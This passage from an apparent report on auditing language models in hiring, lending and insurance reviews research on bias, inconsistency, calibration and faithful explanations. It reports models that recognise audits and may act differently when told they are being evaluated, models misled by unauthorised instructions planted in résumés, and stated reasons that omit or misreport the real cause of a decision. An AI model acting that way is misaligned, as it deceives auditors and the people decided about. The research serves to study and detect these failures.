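4. They asked the models to state the race and gender of each invented applicant, to check that the signal had registered. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.
5. They ran the copies through eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and compared the average scores, allowing for the fact that copies of one application are not independent.

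They had first calculated impact ratios for the real applicants, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white ones if only a score of 5 counted as success, worse if a 4 was enough, and about the same if a 3 was enough. These differences could have come from how the model treated race, from real differences between applicants, or both. In the experiment, where the qualifications were identical, the models scored women moderately higher than men and generally scored black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones.

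The pattern persisted on GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. A later version of the study covered 11 models. The differences in that version were often just a few percentage points, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*.

### Seventy kinds of decision

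In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) applied the method well beyond hiring. They all worked at Anthropic and tested the company's own model, Claude 2. That model is now several generations old, so the results are of historical interest, but researchers still use the test. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), for example, uses it to evaluate a training-based remedy.

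The researchers had a language model suggest decisions that someone might delegate to such a model, and write a paragraph about each with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. They kept the 70 of 96 paragraphs in which "yes" was clearly the better answer for the person. Many of the 70 concern customers, such as whether to approve a refund, pay an insurance claim, raise a credit limit, honour a warranty or allow access to a bank account. Nine ages, three genders and five racial groups give 135 versions of each paragraph, or 9,450 prompts in all. A second set of prompts used a name instead of stating race and gender.

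For each prompt they recorded the probability p that the model would answer "yes", and converted it to log odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates an average effect across all decisions and also lets the effect differ from one decision to another:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε.

Here y is the log odds of a "yes", Xβ is the average effect of age, race and gender, Zu is the adjustment for each type of decision, and ε is the remaining error. The discrimination score is the estimated effect of a characteristic, relative to a white man aged 60. Zero means no difference, and a positive score means a "yes" is more likely for people with that characteristic.

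The score is on the log-odds scale, so its effect in percentage points depends on how often the model approves the baseline applicant. A score of +1 raises approval from 50% to 73%, but from 90% to only 96%. The researchers chose this scale because a difference in percentages would hide a strong preference when the model approves nearly everyone.

Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and disfavoured people over 60. Race and non-binary gender had smaller effects when the model had to infer them from a name, and the advantage for black applicants was no longer statistically significant. Emotional wording increased the differences between groups and a formal bulleted list reduced them, but neither reversed them.

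Tamkin and colleagues reduced the discrimination by adding a few sentences to the end of the prompt. In one version, they told the model that the law forbids it to consider protected characteristics. In another, they asked it to imagine a copy of the profile with those characteristics removed and to decide as it would for that copy. Each version lowered the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which would move a 50% approval rate to 54%, while the decisions stayed closely correlated (about 0.92) with the original ones. They cautioned that they had tested paragraph-long descriptions and that real prompts might contain much longer documents. They did not consider a good result on their test enough to justify using a model in high-risk decisions.

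### Realistic detail and the failure of simple instructions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias instructions still work in more realistic prompts. They first used simple hiring prompts and found, as Tamkin and colleagues had, that the instructions brought the differences close to zero. They then kept the instructions and added ordinary details, such as the employer's name and location, a description of its culture from its public careers page, or a request to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

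The differences returned. Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates grew from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of black candidates. With Meta's company description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before they answered, and came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. These results would have been hard to predict from the separate parts of the prompt.

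Whenever a difference appeared, it favoured black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was causing the gap, but the gap stayed about the same after they deleted it. Some models also inferred race from one line about belonging to a college alumni network, and favoured graduates of historically black colleges. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender.

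Gaebler and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's preferences persisted on long, real files, even with a prompt to follow the EEOC's anti-discrimination guidelines. A lender that adds "ignore race and gender" to its prompt and tests the result on short invented profiles therefore learns little about how the system treats an application with three months of bank statements attached.

Karvonen and Marks's alternative was to change the model's internal calculations. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. They averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about black people, and used the difference between the two averages, after rescaling, to define a direction u. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. For every new activation v, they then substituted

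v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction. If texts about white people averaged 3 on this scale and texts about black people averaged 1, the edit would set every activation to 2 and leave everything unrelated to the direction as it was. They made the same edit for gender.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. It also worked on the college signal, although the researchers had calculated the directions from Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by less than half a point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the other two.

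Few deployers could use this remedy today because it requires access to the model's internal workings. A lender that rents a model usually has no such access, and Karvonen and Marks could apply the remedy only to models whose developers have published those workings. They also tested it only on hiring, with two racial groups and two genders.

### Which groups the models favour

In the studies described so far, models tended to favour women and minority applicants. Other researchers have found the opposite. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) briefly reviews name-based audits. In one, models gave worse advice about people whose names suggested they were women or members of racial minorities, and black women fared worst across 42 prompt templates. In another, hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, though the result varied with the prompt.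 *Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues) cites a test of five models on about 361,000 randomly generated résumés. The models gave women higher scores but penalised black men.

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two people, for example to decide which mortgage applicant should get the loan or which tenant to evict. He presented each pair of documents twice, swapping the gender labels the second time so that neither gender had the better documents overall. When the outcome was desirable, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. When it was undesirable, they chose the man 51.3% of the time, close to parity. The models chose white candidates slightly less often, but this extremely small effect disappeared when he removed the ethnicity labels and left only the names.

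Gao and colleagues offer the age of the model as an explanation for the conflict. They gave 14 models the same task, modelled on the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters: read a job posting and a short profile, and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the black candidate in 443. The net advantage for white names is

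(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%,

or 2.12 percentage points, which is larger than the gap Kline, Rose and Walters had found among human employers.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The gender results shifted similarly. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues think that developers trying to train bias out of their models first overshot and then came closer to neutral.

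That history rests on a single model from 2023, and older results don't fit it. Claude 2, also from 2023, favoured non-white applicants. GPT-3.5 itself favoured women and minorities when Gaebler and colleagues gave it long teaching applications and asked for a summary and a score. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also gave it different material and asked different questions, and either difference could have reversed the result. An auditor can't infer the direction of bias in a lender's model from its release date.

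No one has established why the preferences arise. Tamkin and colleagues suggested that the people who rated answers during training might have had unusual preferences, or that the model might have learned to counteract racism and sexism and then applied the lesson too widely, but they tested neither idea. Without knowing the cause, a provider can't predict whether its next model will favour one group, another or neither.

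### An experiment on the audits themselves

Another possible explanation is the format of the question. Martin Lukk reported in 2026 that models deciding who should receive charitable aid favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with published weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three commercial ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra).

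One experiment used 12 invented profiles for each field from AgentFairBench and gave each profile 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed.

Some of the ranking sets were transparent tests that repeated one profile under four names. Others were disguised by using four profiles of different quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that every racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and list position. No single disguised set looks like a test of bias, because a racial difference would show only when the auditor combines many of them. For comparison, the researchers also included sets in which only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, and disguised sets in which all four names came from the same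 group.

The researchers had planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups in three fields and three formats. None remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, approval rates for black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the overall approval rate was 56%. The predicted reversal did not appear either, but that test was too imprecise to rule out one of the size Lukk had reported.

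Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than white ones in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, and both intervals excluded zero before the correction. Vohra and Ravikiran concede that a reader could see this as a small but consistent advantage. In lending, it would mean one extra point for about one file in 22, which would matter only to applicants near the cut-off.

To test whether their method could detect a disparity, they planted artificial ones of known size in the triage rankings. The method estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were about right but could not be distinguished from zero. After seeing their first results, they collected 12,000 more ranking positions in hiring, which let them rule out a penalty for black names of more than 0.052 places. The largest penalty in Lukk's rankings was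 0.067 places. They could not rule out a penalty that large in lending, where the smallest effect they could reliably detect was 0.132 places.

The order of the list had about as large an effect as anything else they measured. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. The uncertainty is too large to say that position matters more than race or gender. Rozado found a stronger effect in his pairs, where models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time when the outcome was desirable. A lender that has a model compare applicants side by side should shuffle the order and repeat the comparison, to reduce the chance that an applicant loses a loan because of her place in the list.

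The paper's title overstates the results. Neither changing the wording of the instructions nor having the models answer through a software function had a detectable effect. Yet the ethics statement refers to verdicts changing with the wording.

A scheduling error made the wording of an instruction appear to affect the gap in scores between black and white names. Under one reworded instruction, black names scored 0.32 points lower than white ones, but the error had assigned black names to weaker applications in that part of the study. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01. An auditor who had not checked which applications went with which names would have reported discrimination.

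The null result also has limits. The prompts were short, and Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias before they added realistic detail. The researchers ran most of the models with reasoning switched off. When they switched it on for two models, the small rating advantage in hiring nearly disappeared. The samples were small, with twelve profiles per field and five models. Because the researchers allowed ties, their result doesn't rule out a reversal in audits that force the model to rank identical applications.

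### When a model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes an audit might behave differently during it. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their own earlier requests in a new session and asked what each request was for. The models identified every transparent set as a test of fairness when given a list of options, and did so 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

The models also ranked all four candidates equal in every transparent set. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal ranks don't suggest that the models were hiding a preference. Equal ranks are the natural answer for otherwise identical applications, so the transparent sets provide no evidence about how the models treat different people.

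Disguising the sets worked fairly well. When the models answered in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised sets as tests of fairness. When they chose from a list of options, the figure rose to 70%, but it was 74% for disguised sets with no racial contrast, so the options themselves evidently prompted the answer.

Some evidence suggests that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how a model's own values influence its answers, in a task quite unlike a loan decision. When the researchers added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the measured bias fell sharply in almost all the models they tried. Without the note, most models gave little or no clear sign of suspecting a test.

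*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why prompts that resemble bias tests change measured gender bias. These prompts may just look different from the other text that models train on, so a model could respond to them differently without being aware of the test. Either way, the auditor should use ordinary-looking files and vary the names across many separate requests.

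### Insurance claims and everyday errands

Most of this evidence concerns jobs, but Huang and colleagues studied insurance, using 1,388 vehicle claims and six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each prompt contained a photograph of the accident, details of the vehicle and its cover, and a gender field that read male, female, non-binary or not specified. The researchers also varied whether the prompt included the claimant's name and a written account of the accident. This produced 16 versions of each claim and 133,248 evaluations across the six models. The models judged how severe the damage was, whether the claim was eligible and how much to pay.

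None of the models treated men and women significantly differently when the prompt contained both the name and the account. Across all the versions, nine of 432 comparisons between gender categories remained significant after correction, and eight involved non-binary claimants or claimants of unspecified gender. GPT-4o produced seven of them. When the prompt contained a name but no account, it awarded claimants of unspecified gender an average of $288 more than women, and men $128 more than women. Three models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, showed no significant differences in any version.

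Huang and colleagues conclude that an audit that compares only men with women and uses a single prompt can miss disparities. The results support that, but the cause of the disparities is less clear. Every man in the study was called James, every woman Mary, every non-binary claimant Alex and every claimant of unspecified gender Taylor. The advantage for unspecified gender was no longer significant once the researchers removed the names, so GPT-4o may have been responding to "Taylor" as much as to the gender field. Testing several names per category would have settled this. The study also has no correct payout as a baseline, so it can't show whether one group received too much or another too little.

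Customers may soon have AI agents that make claims or bookings for them, and these agents could treat users from different groups differently. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 506 everyday situations in which GPT-5.4 chose differently between two reasonable actions when it played people of different races, gender identities or political views.

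In 20 of the situations, agents chose between a formal channel and an informal one, such as reserving a childcare place through an online portal or by text message. Agents playing Native Americans and Pacific Islanders chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for those playing white, black and Asian people. An agent that texts a firm instead of filling in a form leaves its user with fewer records to support a later refund request or appeal.

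These 506 situations do not show how common such differences are. The researchers were searching for disparities, and when a situation produced none, they could have the model rewrite it up to three times. They did not correct their significance tests for the repeated attempts. When they ran 306 situations on two other models, the groups ranked in much the same order more than 90% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences in most of those 306. But the researchers told the agents whom to play, whereas a commercial agent would have to infer its user's background, if it did so at all.

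Firms that rely on public complaints to find bias may miss differences that match familiar stereotypes. When 500 people in the study compared pairs of these situations and chose which one deserved review more, some dismissed such differences as realistic.

### What a changed name leaves out

A name can suggest social class or foreign birth as well as race, so a model that penalises a name may be reacting to any of these. A null result is also ambiguous, because the model may not have associated the name with a group. Gaebler and colleagues checked for this by asking the models, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not.

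An application can also reveal who wrote it in ways other than the name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites one study in which models made racist judgements from dialect alone, and another in which nine models could detect demographic identity in résumés even after the identifying details had been removed. If the electrician encloses a letter explaining a gap in her income, her way of writing could influence the model whatever name is on the application. Rozado recommends that firms hide applicants' gender and ethnicity from the model but keep monitoring outcomes by group, because hiding those details may not be enough. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real teaching applications, the impact ratios barely changed.

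The files in these experiments range from real to wholly invented. Gaebler and colleagues altered genuine applications, and Karvonen and Marks used genuine résumés. The lending experiments used short synthetic profiles, and the insurance claims include accident accounts that GPT-4o wrote. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and none of them tested a system that a firm was using to make decisions about its customers, with the firm's own rules, thresholds and staff.

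A lender could close much of this gap itself by running its archived applications through the prompt it actually uses, with several names for each group. This test would still leave out the loan officers. To include them, the auditor would have to place altered copies in the officers' normal queue without telling them which files were real, and make sure that no officer saw the same application twice.

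## Experiments on consistency, correctness and stated reasons

A lender's model could treat the electrician identically under forty different names and still refuse her because of random variation between runs, a poorly chosen answer format or a recent update by the provider. The refusal letter could then give a reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Tests that change only the applicant's name can't detect these problems, so researchers have designed other experiments. Most use job applications, exam-style questions or academic papers, and only one of the main studies concerns lending.

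### The same file on another run

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had four current models score 572 CVs against job descriptions seven times, without changing anything, to test their consistency. On any one run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave 5.6% of the CVs a different verdict from its usual one, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave 1.7%. At those rates, a lender's system that assesses 2,000 applicants each quarter would give between 34 and 112 of them a different result from its usual one.

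Most of them would be near the cut-off. Across repeated runs on the same CV, the standard deviation of the scores was about 4.1 points out of 100 for Luna and 1.4 for Sol. Suppose an applicant's average score is 62 and the lender's threshold is 60. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lender would refuse her about 31% of the time using a single run on Luna, and about 8% using a single run on Sol. Averaging seven runs on Luna would reduce the 31% to about 10%.

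Shortlists were less stable than verdicts. On an average run, Luna dropped 29.6% of the CVs in its usual top five for a job and Sol dropped 18.3%, partly because these models often give tied scores.

A deployer can't always switch off a model's randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random each word choice is, but the OpenAI models that Ul Haq and colleagues tested accept only the default temperature when they reason before answering. Vohra and Ravikiran set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but caution that this doesn't guarantee identical answers.

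The other two models, JEV and Laya, return probabilities for preset options instead of writing text. JEV's scores varied by only half a point between runs, which made small biases detectable. Demographic details moved its scores by up to 0.37 points, which was statistically significant. Effects of similar size on Luna were hidden by its variation between runs, so an unstable model can look fairer than a stable one.

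Laya gave exactly the same answers whenever the researchers reran identical files, so an auditor who ran only that test would have found no inconsistency. But when the researchers added a name or one line of demographic information to a CV in its top five, the CV fell off the shortlist 12% to 24% of the time, whichever group the addition suggested.

### Scores, verdicts and rankings

A lender can ask a model for a score, a yes or no, or a ranking. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, measured how much that choice matters. They took 14 jobs in India, including backend engineer and orthopaedic surgeon, and had GPT-5.6 write a baseline résumé for each that showed only the required qualifications. They then made 14 variants of each résumé by removing evidence of up to three required qualifications or adding evidence of up to three preferred ones. This gave them 210 résumés with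 a known order of quality within each job. Fifteen specialists checked a sample of pairs of résumés and agreed with the intended order 80% of the time.

Four models with published weights (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) judged the résumés in six formats. Roy and colleagues averaged repeated answers in the pass-or-fail, grade and score formats, then counted the jobs for which the average fell after three required qualifications were removed from the résumé.

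| Format | What the model returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Shortlist or reject | Shortlisting fell in 14% to 86% of jobs, depending on the model |
| Grade | 1 to 5 | The grade fell in 71% to 100% of jobs |
| Score | 0 to 100 | The score fell in 93% to 100% of jobs |
| Checklist | Each qualification present, absent or unclear | Models detected 26% to 87% of the removals |
| Pair | The stronger of two résumés, or a tie | All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second |
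| Ranking | An order for four résumés | The strongest résumé was most likely to win when it came last |

Pass-or-fail answers hid large differences. Removing three required qualifications from the backend engineer résumé lowered MiniMax's average score for it from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted it every time. Removing only one required qualification didn't lower Nemotron's shortlisting rate for any of the 14 jobs.

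The comparison slightly favours scores because any fall in the average counted, however small, and a 100-point scale can register smaller falls. Random drift alone would lower the score in about half the jobs. The actual figures are far higher, so drift alone does not explain the advantage.

The right cut-off for a score depends on the model. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own pass-or-fail verdicts was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. A score of 60 therefore roughly corresponds to a pass for the first two models and a fail for the other two. A lender that switched models and kept its threshold of 60 could refuse far fewer or far more people without changing its lending policy. For DeepSeek, even the best cut-off reproduced the verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 78%, so that model's scores and verdicts are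 partly inconsistent.

The order of the résumés mattered too. Nemotron chose the stronger of two résumés 58% more often when it came second. Vohra and Ravikiran had found an advantage for whoever came first, as had Rozado, so an auditor can't assume which position helps. Roy and colleagues also varied the names and found no significant overall effect of surnames linked to India's protected castes and tribes. Among names common in the United States, three of the models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron showed 29. For example, its median score for the same surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

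The wording of the request can matter as much as the format. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models review machine-learning conference submissions. Removing one sentence that asked the models neither to inflate nor to deflate their scores raised the share of papers they accepted by 8 to 21 percentage points. Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording had no detectable effect on the gap between groups. But a new sentence in a lender's prompt could lower everyone's chances equally, and a test of group differences would miss it.

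### Confidence and correctness

If a firm wants its staff to check only the doubtful cases, a common shortcut for finding them is to prompt the model to rate its confidence in each answer. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% confidence are correct.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some questions required calculation. Others were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models gave an answer and a probability that it was right, and the researchers graded the probabilities with the Brier score,

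(1/n) Σ (p − y)²,

where n is the number of questions, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A model that guesses among four options and honestly claims 25% confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average.

Five of the 15 models did worse than this honest guesser. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was newer than several of the others.

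ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. The evidence for that is thin, because its score equals the winner's to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Flash-Lite is a better illustration of the danger. It nearly always claimed either to be guessing or to be at least 80% sure, and on some kinds of question it was severely overconfident.

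More recent models can also be overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Suppose a lender sends a file to a loan officer only if the model's confidence is below 90%. If Sol's confidence and accuracy were the same on loan files, it would get about 360 of the 2,000 wrong, and the officer would see very few of them.

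Stated confidence can be even less useful when the question is about a person. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six leading models to judge the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high figure mostly indicated which model had answered.

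Training may be part of the cause. The same paper cites Xie and co-authors, who found that models trained to imitate examples tend to be calibrated, while training that rewards preferred answers makes them overconfident. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe themselves consistently, also cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, can worsen calibration. A provider could act on these findings, but a lender that rents a model usually can't retrain it.

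Correctness is easier to measure when researchers know the right answer in advance. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models on pairs of résumés written so that one candidate was clearly better qualified. Claude Sonnet 4 chose that candidate in 96% of pairs. Models did worse when the résumés were more alike. In lending, the equivalent cases are applicants near the threshold, for whom a mistake is most likely to change the outcome.

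A lender can check its own files to see whether the model makes fewer factual errors when its confidence is high. To learn whether the applicants it normally refuses would repay, the lender could lend to a small random sample of them, but it would have to bear the losses.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

A language model can fluently write the reasons a lender must give for a refusal, but researchers have doubted for several years whether such reasons are true. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can base its answer on a superficial cue in the prompt and then write step-by-step reasoning that justifies the answer on other grounds.

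Later "reasoning models" write at length before they answer, but what they write can still omit real causes of the answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested two of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by planting hints in questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning often did not mention the hint.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses ordinary questions instead. Unfaithful reasoning can show up as a contradiction, such as when a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two opposite questions and argues persuasively each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely.

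Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test doesn't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A model performs a vast number of calculations at once, so a short text must leave most of them out. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When the researchers let models reason at greater length, the rate at which they mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. The researchers conclude that failing to mention the hint doesn't prove reasoning is unfaithful, though they don't claim that all stated reasoning is faithful.

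The objection is a fair point about measurement, and it fits the research that *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews. In that research, reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, and a model could appear faithful while omitting key factors. But an incomplete reason can mislead a customer as badly as a false one.

Suppose two things lowered the electrician's score: her short credit history, and a transfer between her own accounts that the model misclassified as a debt. The letter mentions only the credit history. She waits a year, applies again and is refused again because of the transfer, which she could have explained in one phone call. The letter was specific, well written and accurate in what it included, so she had no reason to suspect that it left anything out.

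In a second experiment, Roy and colleagues checked whether models' stated reasons matched the résumé and the screening rules when user messages or résumés contained instructions that the hiring firm had not authorized. Clear permission rules and clearly separating résumé text from instructions made the models much less likely to obey, though the protection varied between models. The researchers then compared the models' reasons before and after each attack in 2,191 cases where the original decision had gone against the attacker.

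The attempted manipulation created a new problem in the justification in all 93 cases where it reversed the decision, but in only eight of the 2,098 cases where the decision did not change. Almost all of the divergence between decisions and justifications followed a successful manipulation, although Roy and colleagues write that the two "often diverge". Some inconsistency is nearly unavoidable when a manipulation succeeds, because a model that shortlists someone without a required qualification has to either misreport the qualification or break the rule that requires it.

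In one example, the model changed its decision and also its assessment of the same résumé, which went from "not met" to "met". Anyone reading only the final record would find a decision and a reason that agreed. Roy and colleagues caution that they tested only this visible kind of consistency, and that even reasons that pass this test may not describe how the model reached its decision.

Changing the fact cited in a letter and rerunning the file tests only the stated reason. Unstated reasons are much harder to find because a loan file contains thousands of details, any of which might matter. Karvonen and Marks could tell that models' written reasons left out race and gender only because they had suspected those factors and varied them.

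Letters can also differ in quality. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) opens with a hypothetical example in which a system rejects two equally qualified candidates. One is told which gap to address and invited to try again, while the other gets a single curt sentence. An auditor could look for this pattern by comparing refusal letters across groups, since a test of approval rates would not detect it.

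### What a model encodes without acting on it

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), the main lending study, examines the model internals behind decisions that appear fair. Tripathy and Buckmann work at the Bank of England, though the paper is a preliminary draft and doesn't represent the Bank's views. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name typical of black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans.

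Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with published weights, approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs of applications, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the black one. An ordinary paired test would have shown no evidence of discrimination.

The researchers then examined the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. Gemma processes a prompt in 48 successive layers, each producing new activations. At every layer, they subtracted the activation for the white-name version of each application from the one for the black-name version and averaged the results. The size of this average difference, μ, grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The model carried information about the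 names through almost all of its calculations and removed most of it just before answering.

To find out whether this information could affect a decision, they added it back in larger amounts. They replaced an activation h with

h′ = h + αμ,

where α sets the strength of the push. Gemma had approved 32 applications with white names in a smaller test sample. When the researchers pushed these toward the black-name pattern in layers 18 to 24, at a strength of 40, nearly all became refusals. Pushing applications with black names toward the white-name pattern had much less effect.

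Qwen2.5-14B also made equal decisions and had a similar hidden difference, but its decisions on applications with black names were the easier ones to reverse. Llama 3.1 8B made equal decisions too, but stopped giving coherent answers when the researchers altered its activations.

These interventions were far stronger than the effect of a name alone. In two layers that the researchers checked, μ was about 1% of the size of a typical activation, so a push of 40 times μ would be about 40% of that size. As a control, they repeated the test with pairs of names from the same race, and far fewer decisions changed. That suggests race matters beyond the change of name, but the difference between same-race names was also much smaller, so the push may have been weaker.

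Hidden information that doesn't change a decision doesn't harm the person it concerns. Nearly every applicant in this study would have received the same answer under either name. A loan officer who meets applicants often has some idea of their race too, and that knowledge alone isn't discrimination. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether removing the information would be best, since it may serve legitimate purposes in other tasks.

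The researchers showed that very slight retraining, for less than a dollar of computing, could make Gemma discriminate heavily. An automated search also found prompts that lowered approvals for black names without mentioning race, although two of the four best prompts told the model to consider names. These attacks were deliberate, but similar problems could also happen by accident. The researchers cite earlier work in which retraining a model for an unrelated purpose weakened its safeguards, and Karvonen and Marks found that gaps in hiring decisions reappeared when they added ordinary company details to the prompt.

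Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing outputs is not enough and that auditors should also test the model's internals. Their results show that a pass on one configured system is weak evidence about the next. But they detected the discrimination in the altered models by comparing approval rates, which a lender could do without access to the internals. The study therefore supports repeating the paired test after every change at least as strongly as it supports testing the internals.

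An auditor who has a model's weights can already use interpretability methods, which study the model's internal workings, to show that its activations differ by race and that amplifying the difference changes its decisions. Outside auditors of a rented model seldom have the weights. Those who do can sometimes also use these methods to reduce a disparity, as Karvonen and Marks did.

Auditors can't yet use these methods to certify that a model ignores race. Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into thousands of components in the hope that each will correspond to a recognizable concept. They found no component for race, although their other experiment had shown that racial information could reverse decisions. The information may be spread over many components, or the tool may have been too coarse. An auditor who relied on sparse autoencoders alone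 would have wrongly reported that the model had no representation of race. Neither method explains why the model refused a particular applicant.

### When the provider changes the model

Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. Guo had these five and 15 other models rate the same 24 conference papers from 1 to 4, and counted a 3 or 4 as acceptance. The February version, Opus 4.6, accepted 82% of the papers it rated. The next three accepted 46%, 54% and 17%, and the September version, Opus 5.5, accepted 12%.

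Random variation can't explain a change that large. When Guo reran the oldest and newest versions, each changed its decision on only one paper. On 183 other papers drawn at random, acceptance fell by 52 percentage points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, and on 60 papers it fell by 53 points between two versions of Google's Gemini. When the two Opus versions were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the older one accepted 92% and the newer one still accepted 12%.

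The newer model's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version, and it wasn't simply inventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample and found support in the papers for 83% of the newer model's criticisms and 87% of the older one's. Human reviewers gave accepting ratings to the main sample 31% of the time, so the older version was much more generous than people and the newer one much harsher.

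On another 57 papers, the two Opus versions' acceptance rates differed by 44 points, but their rankings had a correlation of 0.73. If a lender's model changed in a similar way, the lender could undo part of the change by setting a new threshold. Some applicants would still move up or down the ranking, because the two versions agreed less closely with each other than two runs of the same version did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.94).

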